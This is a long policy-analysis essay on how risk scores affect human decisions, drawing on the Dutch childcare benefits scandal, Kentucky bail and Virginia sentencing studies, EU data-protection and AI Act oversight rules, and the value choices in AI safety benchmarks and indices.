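Unlike bond investors, who at first chose to use ratings, the Dutch families had no say in how the state scored them. Since 2005 a benefits office within the tax administration has helped parents pay for childcare. It paid advances based on parents' own estimates and recovered any overpayment later. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a clause letting officials depart from the rules in distressing or unforeseen cases. The cabinet refused because the office had so many payments to make that it had to work like a machine, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the report of an inquiry by the lower house of parliament. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later inquiry, added that parliament had left unclear what should happen after a small mistake. In practice, a parent who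 could not prove part of the costs might have to repay everything, and the highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019.

On 21 April 2013 a television programme reported that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names. Officials were already planning to pilot a risk model with the consultancy Deloitte. Four days after the broadcast they decided to speed it up, and they finished, tested and launched the model over a single long weekend. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), the Tweede Kamer's 2024 report of van Nispen's inquiry, found that nobody had written a functional design or assessed the effect on privacy. Experienced staff chose the indicators, and nobody tested them statistically beforehand. The model was meant to find claims likely to contain errors, but in practice people confused the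 risk of error with the risk of fraud.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the office's use of nationality and described the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model compared each claim with past examples of correct and incorrect claims, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Each month staff checked the hundred highest-scoring claims by hand, and the office said that in principle they checked every claim above 0.8. Staff could hold up the payment and ask the parents for documents, but they could not see which indicators had produced the score.

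Formally, the score decided only whom to check, and an official could approve the claim after reading the papers. But she was given the score without the reasons for it, so she could not tell a family flagged for an odd pattern of hours from one flagged largely for being poor. The check was also a risk for the family, since one missing paper could cost them the whole benefit. In 2021 the responsible state secretary told parliament that people whom the model had ranked as most likely to make errors were more likely to face a large correction, because officials had applied the law too strictly.

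One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that the office had used this indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and that doing so was unlawful and discriminatory. The office then dropped it because it no longer helped to predict errors. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros for this and two other uses of nationality data.

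People also used the score for purposes its designers had not intended. In 2016 Deloitte warned that staff did not understand the risk scores, that nobody was retraining the model regularly, and that the scores were playing a growing part in ad hoc checks. The office also passed high scores on to others, inside and outside the tax administration, for use against fraud. These recipients had even less information than the official handling the claim, and could take an estimate of how likely a form was to contain a mistake as a warning about a person.

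Under an earlier risk model at the office, a parent's score changed how staff treated other evidence. If the system flagged something in a low-scoring parent's claim, staff could accept it without asking for documents. The same flag on a high-scoring parent's claim led to an intensive investigation. Two families with identical files could therefore be treated differently before anyone had found anything wrong with either.

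The model did not cause the affair by itself. The 2020 inquiry left risk profiles outside its remit and blamed the harsh law, the treatment of whole groups of parents as suspects, and the refusal of payment plans to parents whom the office accused of intent or gross negligence. The 2024 inquiry could not reconstruct how the model had worked because the finance ministry did not supply the model, its inputs or its results, so it is hard to say how many of the ruined families the score had selected.

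The office stopped using the model in July 2020, the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) told parliament, but the broader practice continued. In April 2024 the government asked the data protection authority how the European rule on automated decisions, the one at issue in the SCHUFA case, applies to tools that select tax returns and benefit claims (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, 2024). The campaign group Bits of Freedom wrote in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) that the authority had found about half of the tax office's selection algorithms to be unsubstantiated and discriminatory. The tax office considers this exaggerated because the authority's letter expresses serious doubts, not a final judgment.

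### Where the evidence is thin

The claim that institutions cut independent assessment because they have a score has the least support. The 2024 inquiry found that Dutch politicians had imposed large savings on the benefit agencies without choosing what to cut, and that service to the public suffered. That would leave officials less time for each family, but the inquiry does not show that managers cut caseworkers because a model could do their job. At the SEC the order was closer to the reverse, since the agency was under pressure to set haircuts with little labour and ratings were already available. Some credit unions relied only on ratings before 2008, but they may never have had analysts to dismiss. Staffing records from before and after an office adopted a score would be better evidence than any of these cases.

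The evidence on blame is better but still indirect. Trustees had a legal reason to prefer a rating to their own opinion, and the Dutch office could hold a payment until an official was satisfied with the papers. Nobody measured what these people expected to happen to them if they were wrong. In the spring of 2013, a Dutch official who let a fraudulent claim through had good reason to fear the next broadcast. An official who wrongly stopped a payment faced a parent with little money and, for the next six years, courts that usually sided with the office. If officials saw it that way, ten to one may understate the difference between the two risks.

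## Do people still decide when they are given a risk score?

An official who fears blame has a reason to follow a risk score she believes is wrong. American courts and welfare agencies have used these scores long enough for researchers to check whether officials do this, by comparing the recorded recommendations with the officials' decisions. In most studies, scores changed decisions much less than their sponsors had hoped, and officials often departed from them. Those departures follow a pattern, which helps explain when officials do defer to a score.

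### How to detect displacement

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which an official departs from the recommendation. A high rate is good evidence that people are still deciding, but a low rate is ambiguous because the official may have agreed with the score anyway. Suppose a judge follows a bail score in 90 cases out of 100, but would have made the same choice in 84 of them without it. The override rate of 10 per cent looks like near-total deference, although the score changed only six decisions.

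Researchers can measure a score's effect better by comparing people just above and below a cut-off. Defendants who score 13 and 14 on a 24-point scale are nearly alike, but a rule may recommend release only for those below 14. If judges release many more of the 13s, the rule probably caused most of the difference. The size of the difference also indicates how closely judges follow the rule, since the release rate would go from 0 to 100 per cent at the cut-off if they always did. However, this method measures the effect only on people near the cut-off, and something else may change there too. In Kentucky, defendants who scored 14 were also noticeably more likely than those who scored 13 to have an earlier felony conviction.

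Comparing decisions before and after a score is introduced can measure its effect on everyone scored, as long as there is a similar group that the score did not affect. But institutions seldom introduce a score without changing other things at the same time. Kentucky's 2011 bail law, which ran to about 150 pages, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences.

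Recorded reasons are the most direct evidence of whether an official can defend a decision without citing the score. But institutions usually require reasons only when an official departs from a recommendation, so an official who follows it leaves no explanation to examine. The reasons that are recorded also vary in quality. A Virginia judge who sentences outside the state's guidelines has to write a justification, while a Kentucky judge could depart from a bail recommendation by saying "flight risk" to a court officer on the telephone.

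Researchers learn most when they randomly choose which cases get a score, or when an error makes some scores wrong, but both are rare. At least one team has given a judge the score in randomly selected bail cases, and a software error in Pennsylvania created an unplanned, less controlled experiment.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a research summary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The version of the score that took effect in March 2011 had twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and having no verified means of support added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer telephoned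 the judge, who could hear the risk level but not the points and decided within a few minutes.

In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. These defendants made up about 90 per cent of cases, but judges had been setting no money bail in only 32 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only 4. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), an earlier study of the same law, found that judges changed how they set bail at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased.

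Kentucky's judges plainly went on deciding, but the effect on the kind of bail they set was larger than the small rise in releases suggests, because many defendants who have to post money can find it and go home anyway. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Kentucky's method of calculating the score did not change in that period, and judges could already hear the risk level before the law. Any change in their behaviour should therefore come mostly from the recommendation rather than from better information about defendants.

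The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants granted bail without money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, while the share for high-risk defendants hardly changed. Judges still required money bail in about half the cases where the law recommended against it.

Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off. After the law, those just below it got bail without money 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. Before the law the gap was already 6.5 points, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because of the felony convictions. The recommendation therefore accounts for up to 6.2 points of the gap, a rise of about 40 per cent on the 16 per cent rate among defendants who scored 14.

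That estimate may be a little high, because the law also made it compulsory for judges to hear the risk level, which some had been ignoring. To find out how many, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. Crossing that line changed the rate by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who heard the level reacted in the same way in both periods, they were using it in 7.9/9.9, or about 80 per cent, of cases before the law. Some of the 6.2 points must then come from the other 20 per cent of cases, where the level was new:

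effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × effect of the label

Labelling a defendant "high" instead of "moderate" can change the rate of lenient bail by at most 8.1 percentage points (6.5/0.8), so the recommendation itself raised the rate by between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more common among defendants near the cutoff.

### Who gets the blame

If recommendations matter only because they carry information, Kentucky's should have done nothing, since judges already had the risk levels. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judge's share of the blame when a released defendant did something wrong. A judge who cares only about blame will set money bail when

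P(misconduct) × C(misconduct) > P(detention) × C(detention)

where each P is a probability and each C is what the outcome costs her. Say, for illustration, that a defendant has an even chance of staying in jail if she asks for money, that an unnecessary detention costs her 1 unit of blame, and that a crime by someone she released costs her 10. She should then ask for money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 5 per cent (0.5/10). If the legislature takes half the blame, the cost of a crime drops to 5 and the break-even point rises to 10 per cent. Defendants between 5 and 10 per cent now go home without paying, although nobody has revised the estimate of how dangerous they are.

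The best evidence that a risk label can change bail decisions without adding information comes from defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and scored zero. A judge could tell in seconds that such a person was low risk, yet lenient bail in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. New information therefore can't be the main cause. Some judges may have worried less about blame, while others may have respected the legislature's wishes or disliked having to state a reason on every call. Court records can't separate these motives.

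The recommendation also affected white and Black defendants differently. An earlier version of Albright (2024) found that, among defendants with low or moderate scores, lenient bail rose by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, although the two groups had received it at nearly the same rate before. This gap shrinks by about three quarters when the analysis allows each judge to respond differently to the law, so most of it comes from differences between judges. On average, judges whose caseloads had a 10-point higher share of Black defendants responded about 4 points less. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that a recommendation may have offered them less political cover in racially mixed counties. Stevenson's study fits this account, since it found no remaining effect on racial disparity after allowing trends to differ by place. Albright's figures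 for both groups probably overstate the recommendation's effect somewhat, because they also include the effect of the new duty to hear the risk level.

The same recommendation thus had about half as much effect for one group as for another, and every judge could truthfully say that she had used her discretion.

### Selective overrides in Virginia

Virginia put its risk score on the cover sheet of its sentencing guidelines, which judges may depart from. The state wanted to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so its sentencing commission set the cut-off to include the lowest-scoring 25 per cent. From July 2002, if a defendant convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence scored below the cut-off, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was ticked on the sheet. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, applied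 both the cut-off method and the before-and-after method to these cases.

The recommendation to divert low-risk defendants from jail or prison affected sentencing. Defendants just inside the low-risk group were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges followed the recommendation in only 44 per cent of cases, and they diverted some defendants who had not been recommended for it. The 6-point difference also means that the great majority of defendants near the cutoff would have received the same decision about jail or prison on either side of it.

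The overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges gave lighter sentences to people with the tick, but they apparently treated its absence as a reason for heavier ones, even though the commission had meant the box only to reduce punishment. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges relied on the score less as the years passed. In about 30 per cent of the cases that seemed eligible, nobody calculated a score, and the commission's staff thought this was more likely where prosecutors had already agreed the sentence.

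The clearest case of judges deliberately overriding the score is their treatment of young defendants. Youth predicts crime well, so being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more prior incarcerations added nine. But courts have long treated young people as less to blame for their actions. Had judges followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. The score measured the chance of a new felony conviction, while judges also weighed culpability. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), estimates that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

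Virginia also scored sex offenders. A high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, and no score could lower it. After scoring began, sentences for rape became about 24 per cent shorter. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that letting out someone who reoffends is far worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. The two economists think a low score served as a second opinion that judges could point to if the release went badly. Albright proposes the same mechanism for Kentucky, but in Virginia it worked against what the score's designers wanted.

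An average can hide large differences between courts. In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the score and disagreed about whether they should use it at all. Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparities in sentencing grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because judges in those courts were harder on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. So although judges statewide overrode the recommendation more than half the time, judges in a few courtrooms may usually have let it decide the outcome.

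The pretrial officers who administer risk assessments also override them. Riley's *Overriding (In)justice* (2024), based on observation of these officers, traces their overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures. Judges who work with them may see a recommendation that an officer has already adjusted, in which case the judges' own override rate understates how much human judgment went into the case.

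### What screeners did with wrong scores

An official who overrides a score might just be ignoring it. Overriding wrong scores more often than correct ones is better evidence of judgment, but researchers can observe this only if they know which scores were wrong.

Workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. The tool converts the estimates into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the case. The worker still decides whether to investigate, but if a child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without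 an investigation.

The county later discovered that faulty database queries had been returning zeros for some of the records, so workers had seen wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers saw and did. The tool's introduction did change the workers' decisions, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's signature.

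The workers had information that the score lacked. They had heard the call, and they could open the records that the tool summarised. A worker who sees a long family history and a low score has grounds for suspicion, even if she does not know that the software is faulty. The finding is limited because most of the errors were small and did not occur at random. Cases with missing records might have differed in other ways that workers noticed. The study could test whether workers spotted a miscalculated score, but not whether they would notice that a correctly calculated score missed something important about a family.

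A related study of Maryland courts examined mistakes people had made when calculating recommended sentences. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, it found that judges tended to go along with mistakes that were too lenient in violent cases and to discount those that were too severe. Wrong numbers therefore do influence decisions, but unevenly, and officials seem better at resisting errors that conflict with their own view of the case.

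### When a score does take over

Many people expect risk scores to cause automation bias, which takes two forms. An official can miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as pilots have done in highly automated cockpits, or act on a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence in front of her. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are.

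De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task affects whether people show automation bias or aversion. Most of the evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a machine or a disease in a patient, where there is a right answer to find. Most of the evidence of aversion comes from forecasts of what people will do, which are bound to be wrong quite often. Bail and sentencing recommendations rest on such forecasts, which may partly explain why judges ignored so many of them. People are more likely to accept the output when they are short of time or the task is complex, and less likely when they have to account for the decision to others.

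A recent trial with doctors fits this division. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group received sound advice throughout, and the other received deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent on the diagnostic reasoning test, and the second about 73 per cent. All the physicians had taken 20 hours of training in using AI critically. The trial was small, and the doctors might have doubted the advice more with real patients, but brief training evidently did not make them good at catching mistakes the chatbot stated confidently.

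Officers of U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement use a risk tool that recommends whether to detain a person during a deportation case. David Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. The agency later stopped the tool from recommending release, which it could do without announcing that it would detain more people. The release rate then fell by half, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the loss of release recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

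Judges handle recommendations to detain quite differently from ICE officers. In a bail study that Hausman cites, judges overrode more than half of these recommendations but only 12 per cent of recommendations to release. The simple blame model would not predict this, since releasing a person against a recommendation exposes a judge to more blame than any other choice. Judges evidently care about other things too. Hausman attributes the ICE officers' behaviour to their lack of independence. An officer's superiors choose the tool and can also discipline him, while a judge answers to voters or a legislature every few years and is used to deciding.

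The cases suggest that scores are more likely to displace officials' judgment where officials depend on the body that set the recommendation and know little about the case beyond the score. The Dutch officials who saw a family's risk score without the indicators behind it were in this position. The Allegheny workers knew more because they had heard the call. Formal authority to override the score is a much poorer guide, because officials had it almost everywhere, including at ICE. But the cases come from a handful of institutions that differ in many ways, and nobody has run a study that varies officials' independence while holding the score fixed.

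### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law addresses the problem by giving individuals rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rule at issue in the SCHUFA case, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". It allows them only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human review and contest the decision.

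Read literally, the word "solely" lets an organisation easily avoid Article 22 by putting an employee at the end of the process and saying that the employee decides. European data protection authorities have responded that the employee's role must be more than a token gesture, and that she must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court reasoned that if the calculation were only preparation, nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the credit agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the score worked.

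This test comes close to measuring whether the score has displaced the lender's judgment, and it is based on lending practice instead of the formal division of roles. But the evidence that lenders drew strongly on SCHUFA's score was that they refused almost everyone whose score was too low. This override rate cannot distinguish lenders who obey a score from lenders who have reviewed the file and agree with it. Proving reliance would take something like Albright's comparison of applicants just above and just below a cut-off, which an individual claimant cannot carry out. By the same measure, Virginia's risk score would probably fall outside the rule, since judges rejected its recommendation to divert more often than they followed it, even though the recommendation shortened sentences by nearly a quarter near the cut-off.

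A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), dealt with what a person can learn about an automated assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an agency might explain how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The first ruling had left open what an agency must disclose, although SCHUFA had refused to reveal its factors and weights.

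Legislators have since been loosening the rule. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions permit most solely automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human review, and they keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They define a decision as solely automated when there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the EU's own Article 22 so that a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision.

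### *State v. Loomis*

American courts have considered what reasons a judge can give for a sentence. In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser offences. The judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that rated Loomis high risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because its workings were a trade secret, and that COMPAS based its prediction on groups of similar offenders rather than on him.

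The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016 but set conditions on the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report containing a COMPAS score must carry a written warning about the score's limits, including the secrecy of its method and doubts about its accuracy for minority defendants. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that courts have generally placed few restrictions on such tools.

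The demand for independent reasons in *Loomis* can expose a judge who has stopped judging and relies only on the score, but it is unlikely to expose partial reliance, which is what the field studies mostly found. Almost any criminal case contains facts that would support a range of sentences. A Virginia judge could list adequate independent factors for a defendant just above the cut-off and for another just below it, and the second defendant's sentence would still be nearly a quarter shorter on average. Neither record would show the score's effect. The judge would probably be sincere in both cases, since people have poor insight into what shifts their decisions by a few months.

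### Article 14 and the critics of human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Article 14 requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that the overseer can remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people by biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

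These duties do not yet apply, so there is no direct evidence on whether Article 14 works. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit, public benefits and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

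Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid decisions made only by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green objects that most of them assume people can do what the policy asks, when research suggests they can't do it reliably. In laboratory experiments, participants using a risk score could not tell how accurate it was, and did not rely on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. He also argues that a human overseer can make a poor tool look acceptable and end up taking the blame for its failures, while the agency that bought it and the company that sold it escape scrutiny.

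The field evidence supports Green in part. The physicians in Pakistan had more training than many overseers will get, and wrong advice still misled them. Overseers may also lose skill as they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began working with an AI system that flags suspicious growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28 per cent before its introduction to 22 per cent after. The study was observational, so patients or workloads may have changed too, but an overseer who has lost practice will be worse at noticing when the machine is wrong. In the Allegheny study, by contrast, hotline workers resisted faulty scores under real working conditions. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia also had little difficulty rejecting the scores, which is partly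 why the policies there failed to meet their goals.

Replies to Green have mostly accepted his evidence but disputed what follows from it. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that people in an automated process may be there to correct errors, but also to treat the subject with dignity, give reasons, slow the process down or carry responsibility. A judge who predicts crime no better than the score may still be worth having for those other purposes, as Virginia's treatment of young defendants suggests, and a policy should state which purposes the person is meant to serve. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux takes the AI Act's oversight requirement as given and proposes treating the overseers themselves with suspicion, since a single official may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows safeguards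 from democratic government, such as fixed terms, collective decisions and review by courts.

Green proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the plan. Kentucky could have met part of this demand by introducing its recommendation in a few counties first. Testing whether officials notice wrong scores is harder. An agency could plant known errors in a trial with old cases, but officials who know their answers have no consequences may be more or less careful than they are at the end of a long shift on the hotline.

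## What human choices are built into AI scores, cut-offs and tiers?

The judges and hotline workers in the field studies could disagree with a score, but other people had already made many of the decisions behind it. When a Virginia judge saw an unticked box, it reflected both a calculation about the defendant and a commission's earlier decision to recommend about a quarter of nonviolent offenders for lighter punishment. Scores for AI systems involve similar decisions about what to test, how to combine the results, where to draw the line and who can make exceptions. The people who made these decisions may have explained them in an appendix or a consultation paper, but users usually receive the number without the explanation. A release committee that reads "62, limit 60" will probably ask whether the 62 is accurate before it asks why the test consisted of written questions or why the limit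 wasn't 50.

### What to measure

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre describe a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. It had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed images with drains from the data, the model's performance fell by more than 20 per cent. The original score was calculated correctly, but it overstated how well the model could find patients who don't yet have a drain, the ones a hospital wants to find.

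An X-ray at least has a right answer, but researchers who examined four fairness benchmarks for language models found that the designers had never clearly defined terms such as "stereotype" and "offensive language". Without clear definitions, nobody can check whether a benchmark succeeds. Eriksson and colleagues also report that results on many popular safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A company can then present a more capable model as a safer one, which critics call "safetywashing".

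Their review collects about a hundred papers that criticise benchmarks, so it can show what goes wrong but not how often. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent test only risks that the designers had defined beforehand, such as toxic language or known tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated. In 68 per cent, the tester sends the model a single message and grades the reply, although people usually hold longer conversations with chatbots.

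Testing for known risks is reasonable, as it is with a car's brakes. Yu and colleagues have a stronger objection to how the benchmarks record failure. In 79 per cent of them, the result is mainly or only a pass rate, so a rude joke and a usable recipe for a bomb can each count as one failure. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. The others rely on their authors' opinion or on labels produced by a language model, or give no reason. Even a finely graded score may not reflect how much harm users experience. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, that does not show that users meet half as much abuse, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to what they encounter.

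People would argue more about these choices if they saw them as choices. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that companies and officials hide them by talking about evaluations as if they were technical standards. An engineering standard is an agreed way of doing something, developed jointly by experts in the field and approved by a recognised body. An AI benchmark may be the work of one laboratory or of a company that sells the model. One public leaderboard lets visitors tick boxes for "Ethics", "Fairness" and "Privacy", as though a recognised body had settled what those words require. In June 2025 the American government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and made evaluations central to its work.

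Abdu and Jacobs worry most that authority over questions once left to specialists in consumer protection, civil rights or privacy is passing to AI specialists who know how to build tests. The paper's evidence is about how people talk, so it doesn't show that any particular decision changed as a result. But it helps explain why a release committee might not question the choice of test.

### How to combine the results

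Most safety scores combine several results, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models for the public, launched a Safety Index built from five evaluations, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects. It includes both because a model that refused everything would otherwise come top. The company combines the two in a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusals more weight because the harms are serious.

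How much more weight can decide which model wins. Suppose, as an invented example, that model A refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests but answers only 70 per cent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90 per cent and answers 95 per cent. A simple weighted average gives these results:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% weight on refusals |
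|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% | 84 | 92.4 |
| B | 90% | 95% | 92.5 | 91 |

If *w* is the weight on refusals, A scores 98*w* + 70(1 − *w*), or 70 + 28*w*, and B scores 95 − 5*w*. They tie when 33*w* = 25, at a weight of about 76 per cent. A higher weight puts A first and a lower one puts B first, with no change to either model.

An 80 per cent weight on refusals treats one extra point of refusals as equal to four points of harmless answers. Whether that is reasonable depends on how bad a harmful answer is and how many people ask for one. Suppose a service gets a million requests on sensitive subjects, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Model A answers 20 of the harmful requests and model B answers 100, but A also refuses about 250,000 more harmless questions than B does. If 100,000 of the million were harmful, A would prevent 8,000 harmful answers instead of 80, and would refuse slightly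 fewer extra harmless questions. The scores would be the same in both cases. Yu and colleagues make a similar calculation and find that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose in use.

Equal weights are also a choice. Artificial Analysis gives each of four categories a quarter of its separate index of model ability, as Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index*. Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall, the average of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A law firm and a chemistry laboratory need different abilities, so both would be unwise to choose a model by its overall score.

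A scale can imply how much each improvement matters, even if nobody chose those weights. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies from A to F and converts the letters to numbers from 4 to 0. Moving from F to D therefore raises a company's score as much as moving from B to A. Some people would say that the first move matters far more, because it is the difference between doing nothing and doing something.

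The Safety Index also reflects choices about what to leave out. It starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response there is "a matter of judgment". It also omits data privacy because so much depends on context. This is a reasonable way to begin, since a score for political even-handedness would mostly measure agreement with whoever chose the right answers. But the name "Safety Index" doesn't reveal these omissions, and a model could rank first while manipulating its users. Someone who buys a model for a school or a counselling service may care most about the missing areas.

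The company's choice of how to run each model also affects comparisons. It tests commercial models through the makers' own services, but it runs downloadable models on its own machines, without the filters a business might add. It says this imitates how a motivated attacker would reach each model. That is a sound way to assess the risk from attackers, but a hospital that installed a downloadable model behind good filters would learn little about its own system from the score.

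### Where to cut

In the United States, a hazardous waste site gets a score from 0 to 100, and a site that reaches 28.50 can go on the national list for federal cleanup. In the 1980 law usually called Superfund, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to rank sites by relative danger and suggested a list of at least 400. When the agency first scored about 700 sites in 1982, a cut-off of 28.50 produced a list of that length. The first published list had 406 sites, according to CLU-IN's *CERCLA Background Handout*.

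In *The Revised Hazard Ranking System* (1990), a set of questions and answers, EPA called the system's cut-off "a management tool" and denied that it separated risky sites from safe ones. *EPA's Priority-Setting*, a review by the National Academies, found that the cut-off had no apparent significance as an absolute level of risk. Even so, sites above it went on to detailed investigation, while EPA marked those below it as needing no further federal action.

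The number also depends on how EPA combined its measurements. The agency scores four routes by which people or nature might meet the waste, namely groundwater, surface water, soil and air, each from 0 to 100. It then squares the four scores, averages the squares and takes the square root. A site that scores 57 for groundwater and 0 for everything else gets

√(57² / 4) = 28.5

and just reaches the list. A plain average would give it 14.25. Under a plain average, in fact, no site with a single dangerous route could ever qualify, because even a perfect 100 for groundwater would average out at 25. The squaring reflects a sensible view that one badly poisoned well matters more than four mild worries, but nobody could guess that view from the figure 28.50.

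According to the National Academies review, members of an EPA work group also decided how much harm to nature should count relative to harm to people, using a method of collecting expert opinions. For each route, the score reflects only the worst substance, so a site with thirty toxic chemicals may score no higher than a site with one. By law, the agency was also supposed to consider public welfare, but the scoring system counts house prices and damage to communities only indirectly, if at all.

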